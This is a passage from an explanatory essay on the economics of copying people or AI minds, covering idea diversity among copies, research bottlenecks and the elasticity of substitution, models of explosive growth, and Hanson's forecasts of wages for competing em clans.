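Copying ten scientists instead of one would restore most of the variety, and the tenth-best scientist in a field is probably not much worse than the best. But the ten would need to think differently from one another, so they shouldn't all be students of the same professor.

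The AI results may exaggerate the problem for human copies. Instances of a model usually start every task from the same state, while human copies would begin to diverge on their first day and continue for years. Developers also train models on people's judgements of their answers, and Kim and colleagues cite research in which models trained this way gave less varied answers. A scientist's education doesn't have quite the same effect. Writing a metaphor also takes seconds, while a copy with a year for her research could discard her first ten ideas.

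In another respect, the AI results may understate how alike copies of a person would think. Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, even though they share only part of their training. Two new copies of a person would share all of hers, including any mistakes she learned from her teachers. An operator can also make a model's answers more random by changing a setting, but people have no equivalent setting.

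Human copies would at least know what the others were likely to think. A copy who had an obvious idea could assume that 999 others had it too, and try something else. But they might all choose the same second idea, so it would be safer to list many possibilities and draw lots. That would spread the copies over every approach the original could imagine, but it wouldn't produce any others.

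## What would copies still have to wait for?

A thousand copies who had drawn lots for a thousand approaches would still have to try them. A mathematician can do most of that in her head, but a biologist needs cells, chemicals and a free incubator, and has to wait for the cells to grow. A bottleneck is anything research needs that more copies can't supply. Nobody doubts that bottlenecks exist, but people disagree about how much they would hold copies back and for how long.

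### Why thinking isn't enough

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, wrote the essay *Thinkism* on his blog The Technium in 2008 in response to people who expected a machine smarter than humans to transform the world within days. In one scenario he quotes, the machine takes a few hours to work out how to design new proteins, emails orders to laboratories that make them, and two days later receives the parts of a new nanotechnology by courier.

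Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". He argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading everything ever published and thinking about it, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but somebody still has to check the simulation against real cells.

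Proteins only partly support Kelly's argument. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, now predicts the shapes of many proteins from their chemical sequences, a problem researchers had failed to solve for decades. But it learned from shapes that experimenters had spent decades measuring. It also solves only one part of designing a drug, and Benjamin Jones writes in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that it has not made the whole process much faster.

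### Amodei's five limits

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is much more hopeful than Kelly but starts from the same problem. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of instances of an AI model, each more able than a Nobel laureate in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. An air force without planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei thinks we should likewise ask how much extra intelligence would help with each task, and how soon. He calls this benefit the "marginal returns to intelligence" and lists five things that could limit it.

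| Limit | Example | What might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments build on earlier ones | Learning from cells in a dish what now takes live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them | Building a bigger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Tiny errors grow so fast in a chaotic system that nobody can predict it far ahead | Very little in general, though better measuring tools help in biology |
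| Constraints from humans | Laws and habits have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight | Better-run clinical trials, or science that makes trials less necessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light, and computing takes a minimum of energy | Nothing |

Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first. He thinks intelligence will eventually get around most of them, though never around physical laws.

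His most detailed estimate is for biology. He guesses that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as CRISPR or a new kind of microscope, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. He thinks many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five or ten. He points out that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, that successful projects are often small ones nobody expected much from, and that many discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. He also thinks most of these discoveries don't depend on each other, so researchers could work on many at once.

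This evidence is weaker than it looks. The same people may make several discoveries because the first one brought them money and staff. Biologists also spent part of those 25 years on experiments to find out what CRISPR did in bacteria, and copies would have had to do those experiments too.

Amodei is very sceptical that biologists could make 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. Both would be at least a hundred times today's pace, but five years leaves time for several rounds of experiments, while one year may not.

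### Doing the waiting in parallel

Copies with enough equipment could shorten some waits by running experiments in parallel. Suppose a biologist needs to do five experiments in sequence. Each takes a year and has two possible results, which determine the next experiment. Working alone, she needs five years. A large team of her copies could start the first experiment, both possible second ones, all four possible third ones and so on, all at the same time. They would have the answer after a year, but would have run 31 experiments instead of five.

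The number of experiments rises quickly, though. Ten rounds with two possible results each would take 1,023 experiments, and five rounds with ten possible results each would take 11,111. The team would also have to know in advance what to do after every result, but the most valuable results are often unexpected. It might do better to design experiments that each reveal more, so that it needs fewer rounds.

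Better ideas could also shorten clinical trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Suppose researchers accept a 5 percent risk of a false positive and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real benefit. They need about 1,560 patients in each group if the drug raises survival from 50 to 55 percent, but only about 17 if it raises survival to 90 percent. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks they could have done it in about two.

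A smaller trial is quicker to set up, but researchers who want to know which patients are alive after five years still have to wait five years. Amodei admits in a footnote that scientists might double the human lifespan within a decade without yet knowing they had.

### The ceiling on partial copying

Economists represent bottlenecks with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At σ = 0, extra units of one input are useless without more of the other, like left shoes without right ones. When σ is between 0 and 1, more of the abundant input helps, but the scarce input still limits output. At 1 or above, enough of one input can make up for any shortage of another.

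Suppose unlimited copies can do a share α (alpha) of research tasks, while *L* people do the rest. Compared with what the people could do alone, research can then rise at most by the factor

(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

A laboratory of 100 people shows where this comes from. Its projects go through ten steps, with ten people working on each. Each step takes a month, so a project takes ten months. Copies then take over nine of the steps and finish them instantly, and the 90 people freed from those steps join the ten working on the last one. With ten times the staff, that step takes a tenth of a month, so the whole project takes a hundredth of the original time. If the copies had taken over only five steps, each remaining step would have twenty people and take half a month. The project would then take two and a half months, a quarter of the original time. These are the results at σ = 0.5.

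In that laboratory, most people sit idle while someone else's step is under way. If it started a new project every month, it would finish one a month even without the copies. With copies doing nine of the steps, it could finish ten a month, because the hundred people on the last step can handle only ten. Its output would therefore rise tenfold, the result at σ = 0, rather than a hundredfold.

The general formula works the same way. Research effort is

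R = [∫ r(j)^((σ−1)/σ) dj]^(σ/(σ−1))

where *r*(*j*) is how much of task *j* gets done. When σ is below 1, the exponent inside the brackets is negative, so a task that copies do without limit adds nothing to the sum. Each remaining task gets *L*/(1−α) people instead of *L*, and simplifying gives the ceiling.

| Share of tasks that copies can do | Ceiling at σ = 0 | Ceiling at σ = 0.3 | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 | Ceiling at σ = 0.8 |
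|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times | 32 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times | 100,000 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times | 10 billion times |

Even these ceilings may be too high, because they assume that adding people can speed up a task, and adding people doesn't make cells grow faster. If nothing can speed up the remaining tasks, copies who do 90 percent of the work increase research only tenfold at σ = 0.5, and not at all at σ = 0.

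The share of tasks also depends on the kind of copy. Copies from the Duplicator have hands, so with the right training they could do everything human researchers do, and would wait only for equipment, materials and results. An em or an instance of an AI model would also need robots or people to do the physical work.

### How strong are the bottlenecks?

Benjamin Jones applies this reasoning to a research budget that pays for both people and machines. He usually assumes that σ is 0.5 and that machines account for a third of spending. In some examples, he also assumes that machines already do half of the tasks. If all those machines became infinitely productive, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. If AI did half of the machines' work and the rest became no more productive, infinitely productive AI would speed up progress by only 44 percent.

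Taking over people's tasks makes much more difference. If machines became infinitely productive and also took over a quarter of human researchers' tasks, progress could be four times as fast. If they took over 90 percent, it could be 225 times as fast. (This is higher than the 100 in the table because Jones also assumes that existing machines improve without limit.) To make progress ten times as fast, AI would have to take over about half of the human tasks, however brilliant it was at them. Jones expects large gains in pure mathematics and software, which are nearly all thinking, and possibly modest ones in drug development or particle physics.

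His value for σ comes from research he did with Mohammad Ahmadpoor on hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found that σ was below 1 in all of them and about 0.5 in the typical one. But they estimated it from differences between the people on research teams, so it measures how well a strong colleague makes up for a weak one. That may be quite different from how well abundant thinking makes up for a shortage of mice.

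In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) notes that his computer takes a minute to do a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. He explains that people still have to decide which calculation to do and which hypothesis to test. That is a good reason not to expect too much from faster calculators, but a copy of a good economist could choose hypotheses too, so the example applies less to copying.

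Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti assume even stronger bottlenecks. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they describe tasks as weak links, since a chain is only as strong as its weakest one, and set σ at 0.3 for tasks across the economy. They cite a review in which estimates of how easily capital replaces labour average 0.3, although some recent estimates are between 0.4 and 0.7. They also note that a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of business income going to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent. If σ is below 1, an input that becomes very plentiful should earn a smaller share.

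If an input accounts for a share *s* of costs and suddenly becomes unlimited, while everything else stays the same, their model implies that output rises by the factor

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of the American economy, so making it infinitely productive would raise output by about 2 percent at σ = 0.5, and by less at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider cognitive work that accounts for a third of the economy. Making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3. They assume the people who used to do this work don't move to other jobs, so these are short-run estimates.

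We can use the same formula for the Duplicator. Labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. If copies supplied unlimited labour but laboratories and equipment stayed the same, research would triple at σ = 0.5 and rise by only 60 percent at σ = 0.3. If the copies were also free, and research institutes spent the savings on more equipment, research would increase ninefold at σ = 0.5 and nearly fivefold at σ = 0.3.

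Jones and Tonetti's history also suggests that the range of tasks machines can do matters more than how well they do a few of them. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but had kept adopting better machines for the tasks already automated, they would have lost 87 percent of the productivity growth that followed. The estimate is rough because it depends on σ and because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to date when machines took over each task, which they call a "heroic measurement".

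### Ideas still have to spread

Copies could get past every bottleneck in the laboratory and still change little outside it. Nathan Goldschlag and Adam Ozimek, economists at the American research organisation Economic Innovation Group, make this argument in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*. They start from the usual conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find. For example, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years now takes 18 times as much research as in 1971. If that were the main reason for slow growth, adding researchers would be the obvious solution.

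But Goldschlag and Ozimek report newer research by Teresa Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues that followed American firms' research spending, patents and growth for more than four decades. Firms were getting at least as many ideas per dollar as before, and ideas helped a firm grow about as much as they used to. Growth had slowed for some reason common to all firms, which the research doesn't identify. Goldschlag and Ozimek suggest that ideas may be spreading more slowly from leading firms to others, that the labour force is growing more slowly, and that established firms may use regulation and political connections to hold back competitors.

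This is hard to interpret, because a firm can grow by taking customers from its rivals without the economy gaining much. Even so, if Goldschlag and Ozimek are right, a thousand copies of an inventor could give a company many good designs that most of its industry never uses.

Copying might help with this. In a 2026 post on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith uses the German company Zeiss, which makes extraordinarily smooth mirrors for chipmaking machines, as an example of knowledge that hardly spreads. Nobody can write down how Zeiss does it, because the knowledge consists of many small tricks that different employees know, often without realising it. A state copy would remember her own tricks even if she couldn't explain them. One copied engineer wouldn't know enough of them, but a copied workforce might be able to start a second Zeiss once somebody had built it a factory. Smith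 thinks AI could instead use cameras and sensors to learn these tricks from people at work.

### Could copies build what they lack?

Carl Shulman thinks copies could overcome most of these shortages by building more of everything. When Rob Wiblin asked him in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* whether extra intelligence might soon stop being useful, Shulman agreed that it would for some tasks. Even with an economy a trillion times larger, he said, people might be able to forecast local storms only about a week further ahead. But his argument doesn't depend on minds much better than today's best. Japan produces far more than Singapore because it has many more people doing the same kinds of work, and copies could expand an economy in the same way.

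The comparison only works if everything else expands too. Japan has more factories and laboratories than Singapore as well as more people, and a thousand scientists sharing one laboratory would not have that advantage. So Wiblin asked whether construction could speed up a hundredfold or a thousandfold. Shulman answered that it already has. About ten million people once lived on Earth with little more than stone axes, and eight billion people now produce vastly more. A larger population needs more power stations, but it also has more people to build them.

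That growth shows how much production can expand, but it took thousands of years. Shulman expects robots to make production grow much faster. He also thinks there is enough energy. Even 5 to 10 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could supply a million watts per person. The brain uses about 20 watts, so if computers became as efficient, that would be enough to run 50,000 minds per person. Local rules prevent much building in New York and San Francisco, but China and Dubai have put up whole cities quickly, and he expects more places to allow building when it becomes more profitable.

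Shulman also agrees with the economists' weak-links argument, in which σ is below 1. When Wiblin asked why growth hadn't already risen if computers were so powerful, Shulman replied that computers could do only a small share of the economy's tasks, so billions of times more arithmetic was worth little while everything else stayed the same. He expects a different result from AI because he thinks AI and robots will eventually do practically everything. In the formula, α would then reach 1 and there would be no ceiling.

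So Shulman and the economists disagree mainly about how many tasks copies and robots could take over, and how soon, rather than about σ. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, criticises Jones and Tonetti on similar grounds. Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario has growth of 13 percent a year by 2040, while the blogger expects at least 30 percent, because automation may come sooner than they assume.

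Kelly and Amodei also disagree mostly about time. Both accept that experiments are slow, but Kelly expects major advances such as immortality to need many generations of experiments, while Amodei thinks a few rounds might achieve a great deal. Some readers think even Amodei is too cautious. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a response on the forum LessWrong, argues that for most of the bottlenecks Amodei describes, it is hard to be confident that nobody could find a way around them.

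The value of σ matters most while copies can do many but not all research tasks. If they can do 90 percent, the ceiling is 27 times at Jones and Tonetti's value and 100 times at Benjamin Jones's. σ depends partly on how much time people have to adjust. Jones and Tonetti note that capital replaces labour more easily once firms can change which tasks they give to machines. A biologist who runs out of mice today can do very little about it, however many copies she has. Given ten years, the copies might breed more mice, build more laboratories, or find a way to do the experiment without mice.

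## Would copying make economic growth accelerate?

Copies who can build laboratories can also earn money to pay for more copies. If a government copied every researcher a thousand times and then stopped, technology would advance rapidly at first, but in the long run it would grow no faster than before. If the extra output instead paid for more copies, who then produced even more, growth might keep accelerating until some resource ran out. Arguments about "explosive growth" often fail to distinguish these two cases.

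### Copying every researcher once

Multiplying research effort by *N* multiplies technology's growth rate, δ R^λ / A^β, by *N*^λ at once. But as technology pulls ahead of where it would have been, *A*^β rises too. Growth is back to its old rate when *A*^β is also *N*^λ times as high as it would have been without the copies. Technology itself is then

N^(λ/β)

times as high. This is a level effect, because the lead lasts but stops widening.

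*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), an essay on what rapid AI progress would bring, uses a difficulty parameter of β = 2.4. With that value, a thousand times the research effort would eventually raise the level of technology about 8.7-fold if λ is 0.75, but only about 1.8-fold if λ is 0.2.

The second figure is probably too pessimistic, because the value of 2.4 for β comes from assuming that λ is 0.75. MacAskill and Moorhouse take research effort to grow by 4 percent a year and technology by 1.25 percent. If λ were 0.2, β would have to be about 0.64 to fit those rates, and the final rise would again be 8.7 times, though it would take far longer to arrive.

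| Time since copying | Technology compared with no copying, if λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 | The same, if λ = 0.2 and β = 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.1 times | 1.04 times |
| 10 years | 5.0 times | 1.4 times |
| 50 years | 7.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 100 years | 8.5 times | 4.6 times |
| Eventually | 8.7 times | 8.7 times |

A rise of 8.7 times is about 170 years of progress at the ordinary rate, so a level effect can be very large. But in the faster case, technology's growth slows from over 200 percent a year at the start to about 36 percent after one year and under 5 percent after ten.

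It would also take many copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that there are roughly ten million working researchers. Multiplying their effort by a thousand would require about 500 million copies of a woman who does the work of twenty researchers, and enough laboratories for all of them.

### When output pays for more copies

Karnofsky is interested in the second case. More people have more ideas, more ideas raise output, and more output makes it possible to create more people. He illustrates the loop with an economy of 100 people who produce one unit each. Ten units of output are enough to make one more copy, and the 100 people have five ideas a year, which together raise productivity by 5 percent.

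The table projects this forward, assuming one idea for every twenty people and that each idea is worth 1 percent. In the fourth column, ideas get harder to find as productivity rises, with λ = 1 and β = 3.1, the corresponding estimate for the American economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. In the last column, nobody makes copies.

| Year | People | Output | Output if ideas get harder to find | Output without copying |
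|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 151 | 189 | 180 | 122 |
| 10 | 302 | 607 | 409 | 155 |
| 15 | 1,085 | 6,429 | 1,062 | 198 |
| 20 | 1.3 million | 8 billion | 3,351 | 253 |

Growth accelerates here, the opposite of what happens after a single round of copying. It begins at 15.5 percent a year, reaches 38 percent in year 10, and passes 140 percent in year 15. If ideas are harder to find, the takeoff still happens, but later. Output in that case grows by about 20 percent a year in year 10 and about 60 percent a year by year 30, when it has reached 96,000 units.

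The 8 billion figure is unrealistic because the example leaves out land, mining and delays, and a population can't grow 25-fold in a year. Karnofsky accepts that some natural limit would eventually stop the growth, but he thinks the economy could double every year or even every month before then, compared with every few decades now.

Karnofsky also thinks this loop operated for most of history. People who grew more food had more surviving children, and some of those children had ideas. Then, in the demographic transition, people started having fewer children as they became richer. Output still led to more ideas but no longer to more people, and growth settled down to a fairly steady rate. Copies don't need the time, energy and money that parents spend raising children, so Karnofsky expects the Duplicator to close the loop again.

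### The condition for an explosion

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) work out when such a loop accelerates. They write about AI that can do people's jobs, but the mathematics only requires that money can buy more workers.

A simplified version goes as follows. Let *F* stand for everything in production that people can make more of, such as machines and, with copying, workers. With technology held fixed, output rises in proportion to *F*^d. If doubling *F* doubles output, *d* is 1. If something essential stays scarce, such as land, *d* is less than 1. Research effort grows along with *F*, so by the reasoning behind the level effect, technology eventually rises in proportion to *F*^r, where *r* is λ/β. Output is therefore proportional to

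F^(r+d)

If people reinvest a constant share of output, *F* grows at a rate proportional to output divided by *F*, or *F*^(r+d−1). When *r* + *d* is above 1, growth accelerates as the economy gets bigger. When the sum is exactly 1, growth is steady. When it is below 1, growth slows because each round of investment adds proportionally less than the last.

Erdil and Besiroglu take *r* to be about 0.32, based on estimates by Bloom and colleagues, so growth accelerates only if *d* is above 0.68. At *d* = 1, doubling *F* multiplies output by 2.5 and the growth rate by 1.25. At *d* = 0.5, doubling *F* multiplies output by less than 1.8, and the growth rate falls by about 12 percent.

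The main question is therefore how large *d* is. If *d* is 1, any progress at all is enough for growth to accelerate, however hard ideas become to find. There is good reason to expect *d* to be close to 1, because a second copy of the whole economy, with the same people and machines, ought to produce as much as the first. But nobody can copy the land the economy uses. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that people use only about a thousandth as much energy as reaches the Earth from the sun, and have built on about 1.5 percent of the habitable land. They conclude that output could grow at least a hundredfold before energy or land ran short. At 30 percent a year, their threshold for explosive growth, a hundredfold increase would take about 18 years.

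Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" (a probability of 33 to 66 percent) if AI comes to do nearly all the work people do. They give regulation, scarce inputs, slow automation and unreliable AI each a 10 to 33 percent chance of preventing it. If these four obstacles were independent, the chance that none of them would prevent it would be between 20 and 66 percent. They think the obstacles aren't independent, because minds good enough to get around one would probably get around others, which raises the chance of overcoming all four.

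### Has the loop ever run?

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) tested the loop against world population growth since one million BC. Kremer assumed that each person is equally likely to invent something, that everyone can use the invention, and that the population grows to whatever size the available technology can feed. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas, so the population should grow at twice the percentage rate.

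The figures fit surprisingly well. In 10,000 BC the population was about 4 million and growing by 0.0045 percent a year. In 1960 it was 3 billion and growing by 2 percent a year, so the population had risen about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold. Growth has since levelled off and fallen, which Kremer explains by people having fewer children once their incomes are high enough.

Many other things changed over those twelve thousand years, so the trend alone doesn't show that population size was the cause. Kremer's better evidence comes from societies that had no contact with one another and so couldn't borrow each other's inventions. Those that started with more people later had faster technological progress and population growth. But there are few such societies, and the comparison doesn't work for modern countries. Belgium is richer than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the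 Congo) despite having fewer people, because Belgians can use what everyone else has invented.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, estimated that world output grew from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (4 million people each living on $400 a year) to about $74 trillion in 2019. He fitted a model in which growth can speed up as the economy gets larger, and added random shocks to represent events such as the Black Death. The model fits well, but when he runs it forward from 2019, output becomes infinite, most likely around 2047, give or take 16 years.

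Output can't become infinite, and Roodman doesn't expect it to. He treats the infinity as a sign that the model stops working somewhere beyond the range of the data. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, output in the model shot upward and then collapsed. Such predictions also have a poor record. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended the trend in world population and calculated that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. They didn't mean this very seriously, and population growth peaked eight years after they published.

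Roodman's model also fits two important periods poorly. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the paths the model generates from earlier data, and it was surprisingly high again in 1870 and 1913, so the Industrial Revolution looks like more than the continuation of a smooth curve. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts.

Defenders of the loop can explain the recent slowdown. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, models in which ideas get harder to find don't predict faster growth after 1880, because they need an exponentially growing population just to keep growth steady. The same models predict acceleration if output starts to produce people again. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, likewise explains both the long acceleration and the steady 150 years since by adding the demographic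 transition to standard growth theory. This account is reasonable, but it means we can't use the last century and a half, for which we have the best data, to test whether the loop would start again.

The older data are much worse. Hanson (2000) points out that the population figures for 25,000 BC and earlier come from one author, who cited no sources and never published them in a peer-reviewed journal. Kremer used them too. Roodman starts in 10,000 BC partly because earlier figures are conjectural, but even his first few points are rough estimates. Erdil and Besiroglu also give some weight to historians and economists who think institutions, such as secure property rights, mattered more than population size. If institutions did matter more, a much larger population might not bring much faster growth.

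This history may also be a poor guide to what copies could do today, because ideas may have been easier to find in the past. When Kremer allows ideas to get harder to find, growth in his model accelerates only if β times land's share of income is less than 1. He calls one-third a generous estimate of that share. With Bloom and colleagues' modern value of β, 3.1, the product is 1.03, so growth in a farming economy would not quite have accelerated. With a land share of 0.1, which Kremer uses in another example, it would have accelerated strongly. Since growth did accelerate, either land's share was less than one-third or ideas were easier to find than they are now.

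### Three centuries of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse start when AI systems together do as much research as all human researchers. Without relying on the loop, they assume that research effort then multiplies by five every year for a decade, ending up about ten million times as high. They call this their conservative scenario. (Whether AI could keep growing that fast is discussed later.) At λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, they calculate that technology would rise about 50-fold, or over 300 years of progress at the usual rate. Solving the same equation in continuous time gives a rise nearer 33-fold, or about 280 years, which hardly changes their argument.

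A ten-millionfold increase in research effort produces relatively little progress because ideas get harder to find so quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require research effort to rise about 600-fold, or roughly double every year.

Their result depends on λ staying at 0.75 while research effort increases far more than anyone has observed. In a footnote they try a less favourable assumption, credited to the economist Philip Trammell, that researchers first do the work that is easiest to divide. Extra researchers then become less and less useful, until almost all the remaining work is experiments that have to be done one after another. Under this assumption, the growth rate of technology rises with the logarithm of research effort, so each tenfold increase in researchers adds the same 2.6 percentage points to growth, whether from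 one million to ten million or from a billion to ten billion.

After a ten-millionfold increase, technology would be growing by 19.6 percent a year, thirteen times the 1.5 percent that MacAskill and Moorhouse assume for today in this example. It would reach that rate only at the end of the decade, so over the whole ten years technology would rise a little less than threefold, which is about 70 years of ordinary progress instead of 300. This version also leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that once they include it, the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear".

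Both versions describe a jump, though a huge one that lasts ten years. Research effort grows because AI gets cheaper and better, not because income from the new technology funds more research. If effort stopped growing after the decade, the growth rate would start to fall, as it does after a single round of copying.

### An economy that doubles every month

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson makes the much bolder forecast that output will double every month or even faster once brain emulations are cheap. The most recent doubling of world output took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019, so monthly doubling would be more than 200 times as fast.

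In a 2016 exchange with Hanson on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan called this the book's "single craziest claim". He thinks there are hundreds of bottlenecks, from natural resources to zoning, and that even the most permissive governments have plenty of rules. He also argues that almost all fantastic predictions turn out to be false, so we should believe one only on overwhelming evidence. Caplan allows a 1 percent chance that ems will appear within a century, but thinks that even if they do, a one in a million chance of monthly doubling is generous. In another Econlib post, he writes that the world economy will never double in a single year, whatever happens with AI.

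Hanson replied that people could have said the same before farming or before industry. Obstacles did delay both, but people eventually overcame them, and growth became many times faster. He also thinks a city or country that removed its obstacles might quickly dominate the world, so there would be a strong reason to remove them. Caplan answered that doubling the economy every month means overcoming an "accelerating series of bottlenecks", because faster change runs into more of them. He thought Hanson was applying standard growth theory to a situation it was never designed for.

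Hanson's precedents show that growth rates can rise a great deal. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that growth has sped up about 30-fold since the agricultural era, but this took thousands of years. Kremer's figures imply that population grew about 230 times as fast in 4000 BC as it had a million years earlier. That is the scale of change Hanson's argument requires, but the comparison relies on the weakest data of all.

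Caplan's claim about annual doubling is harder to defend than his claim about monthly doubling. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of his readers, asked which part of the economy no technological advance could ever double in a year, and Caplan's list of bottlenecks doesn't include one. But an economy that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year. If energy use rose in step with output, after ten doublings it would equal all the solar energy that reaches the Earth. That would take ten months in Hanson's economy and ten years in one that doubled annually. Ems might need far less energy for each unit of output, but somebody would still have to build the power stations and computers at that speed.

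### What would turn a jump into an explosion?

Whether growth would keep accelerating depends largely on whether the copies only do research. Suppose a country uses the Duplicator only for scientists. The only other input to production that it can multiply is its stock of machines and buildings, which Erdil and Besiroglu give a weight of 0.3. The sum of *r* and *d* is then 0.62, well short of 1, even if the country spends a constant share of its growing output on more copies. With the ordinary population growing by 1 percent a year, long-run growth in income per person would rise from about 0.5 to 0.8 percent. But growth would not keep accelerating, because the economy would run short of people to build and operate what the scientists invented. An explosion would require copies or robots to do the ordinary jobs too.

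The price of a copy also matters. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if extra workers are cheap enough, output could grow by 30 percent a year without any new ideas. An economy that invests 20 percent of its output would need to add workers for about $15,000 each, while one that invests 40 percent could pay about $40,000 each. They estimate that enough computing hardware to match a human brain costs roughly $15,000, though it could easily cost ten times that. A copy from the Duplicator would also need food and housing.

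If we count the copies as people, this kind of growth makes the economy bigger without making the average person richer. Doubling the number of workers and machines doubles output, but it also doubles the number of people who share it. Incomes could rise for the original population if the copies consumed very little, or for everyone if some copies had good ideas.

The number of copies will also keep growing only if someone wants more of them. People in rich countries could afford far more children than their great-grandparents had, but chose to have fewer. Firms might behave differently, since a firm that can buy workers the way it buys machines will keep buying as long as each one earns more than it costs.

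## Who would be copied, and how would work and pay change?

If firms can buy copies of people, every firm will want copies of the best accountant, even if she is only slightly better than the others, as long as her copies cost no more to run. The second-best accountant in the world may then have no work.

### Why a small advantage can earn a fortune

The economist Sherwin Rosen studied a milder version of this problem in his 1981 paper "The Economics of Superstars". According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly Competitive Superstars*, he noticed that top performers have very large incomes and earn far more than those just below them, although most customers can hardly tell the two groups apart.

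Rosen's explanation is that people will pay more for the best performance, since several mediocre ones don't add up to a great one, and that recordings and broadcasts let one performer reach an enormous audience at little extra cost. If a million people each want one recording of a violin concerto, each might pay 50 cents more for the best violinist's version than for the second-best's. Even if the second-best violinist sells his recording at cost, the best can charge almost 50 cents more for hers and still sell to everyone. She earns nearly $500,000 and he earns nothing. If they could play only in a thousand-seat hall, her advantage would be worth $500 a night.

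A recording can only repeat what the violinist has already played, but a copy of her could teach a pupil or learn a new concerto. The Duplicator would therefore bring superstar economics to surgeons, teachers and engineers, whose work takes their personal attention. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) similarly argues that one successful AI agent can hold many jobs at once, so it might monopolise a labour market, which no human worker could do.

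Unlike a recording, a copy of a person needs an income to live on, and copies of the same person would compete with each other for the same jobs. Together they might earn a fortune while each earned very little.

### Hanson's thousand clans

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) works out how competition would affect brain emulations, or "ems", assuming that ems are cheap, markets are competitive and governments mostly leave them alone. Employers would look for the best person for each kind of job, and they would need few originals because one person's ems could fill any number of positions. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that scanning one brain and copying the result many times is also cheaper than scanning many brains.

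Hanson calls all the copies of one original a clan, and he expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book in the magazine Reason, describes clans of billions or even trillions of copies, all made from between a few hundred and a thousand originals. Everyone would know each clan by a single name, such as "John". The average em would be about as elite as a billionaire, a head of state or an Olympic gold medallist is today.

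Being elite would not make ems well paid. Suppose the hardware and power for one em cost $10,000 a year and accountants earn $100,000 (both figures are invented). Whoever runs a copy of John as an accountant gains $90,000 a year, so John's clan will make more copies. If no one else had ems, the clan could act as a monopolist and stop copying before accountants' pay fell much.

Now suppose each copy in a second clan, Jane's, does 95 percent as much work as a copy of John. If John's copies charge $100,000 a year, Jane's can charge $90,000 and take every job. The clans keep undercutting each other until Jane's copies charge only the $10,000 it costs to run them. A copy of John does slightly more work, so employers will pay up to $10,526 for him. That leaves each John $526 a year above his running costs, and Jane's clan gets no accounting work. A billion working Johns have a combined surplus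 of $526 billion. As in Rosen's result, a small advantage in ability earns a fortune, but here the fortune is split among a billion poor people.

Hanson himself makes a looser estimate. Once people have scanned about a thousand humans who compete for jobs, and found about a thousand useful ways to adjust an em's mind, he thinks almost all wages will fall to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Most ems who receive wages will earn about the same. He still expects wages as a whole to make up a larger share of world income than today, presumably because there will be so many more workers. Most of what the ems produce will be things they need to exist. Hanson told a reader of Bryan Caplan's first Econlib review that their output would be mainly computers, energy, cooling and buildings.

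People with bodies couldn't live on these wages, so Hanson expects them to lose nearly all their jobs and live on their investments. Ems would be poor, but they would not be hungry, ill or dirty. He thinks they might work twelve hours a day, but they would spend their short leisure hours in beautiful virtual surroundings.

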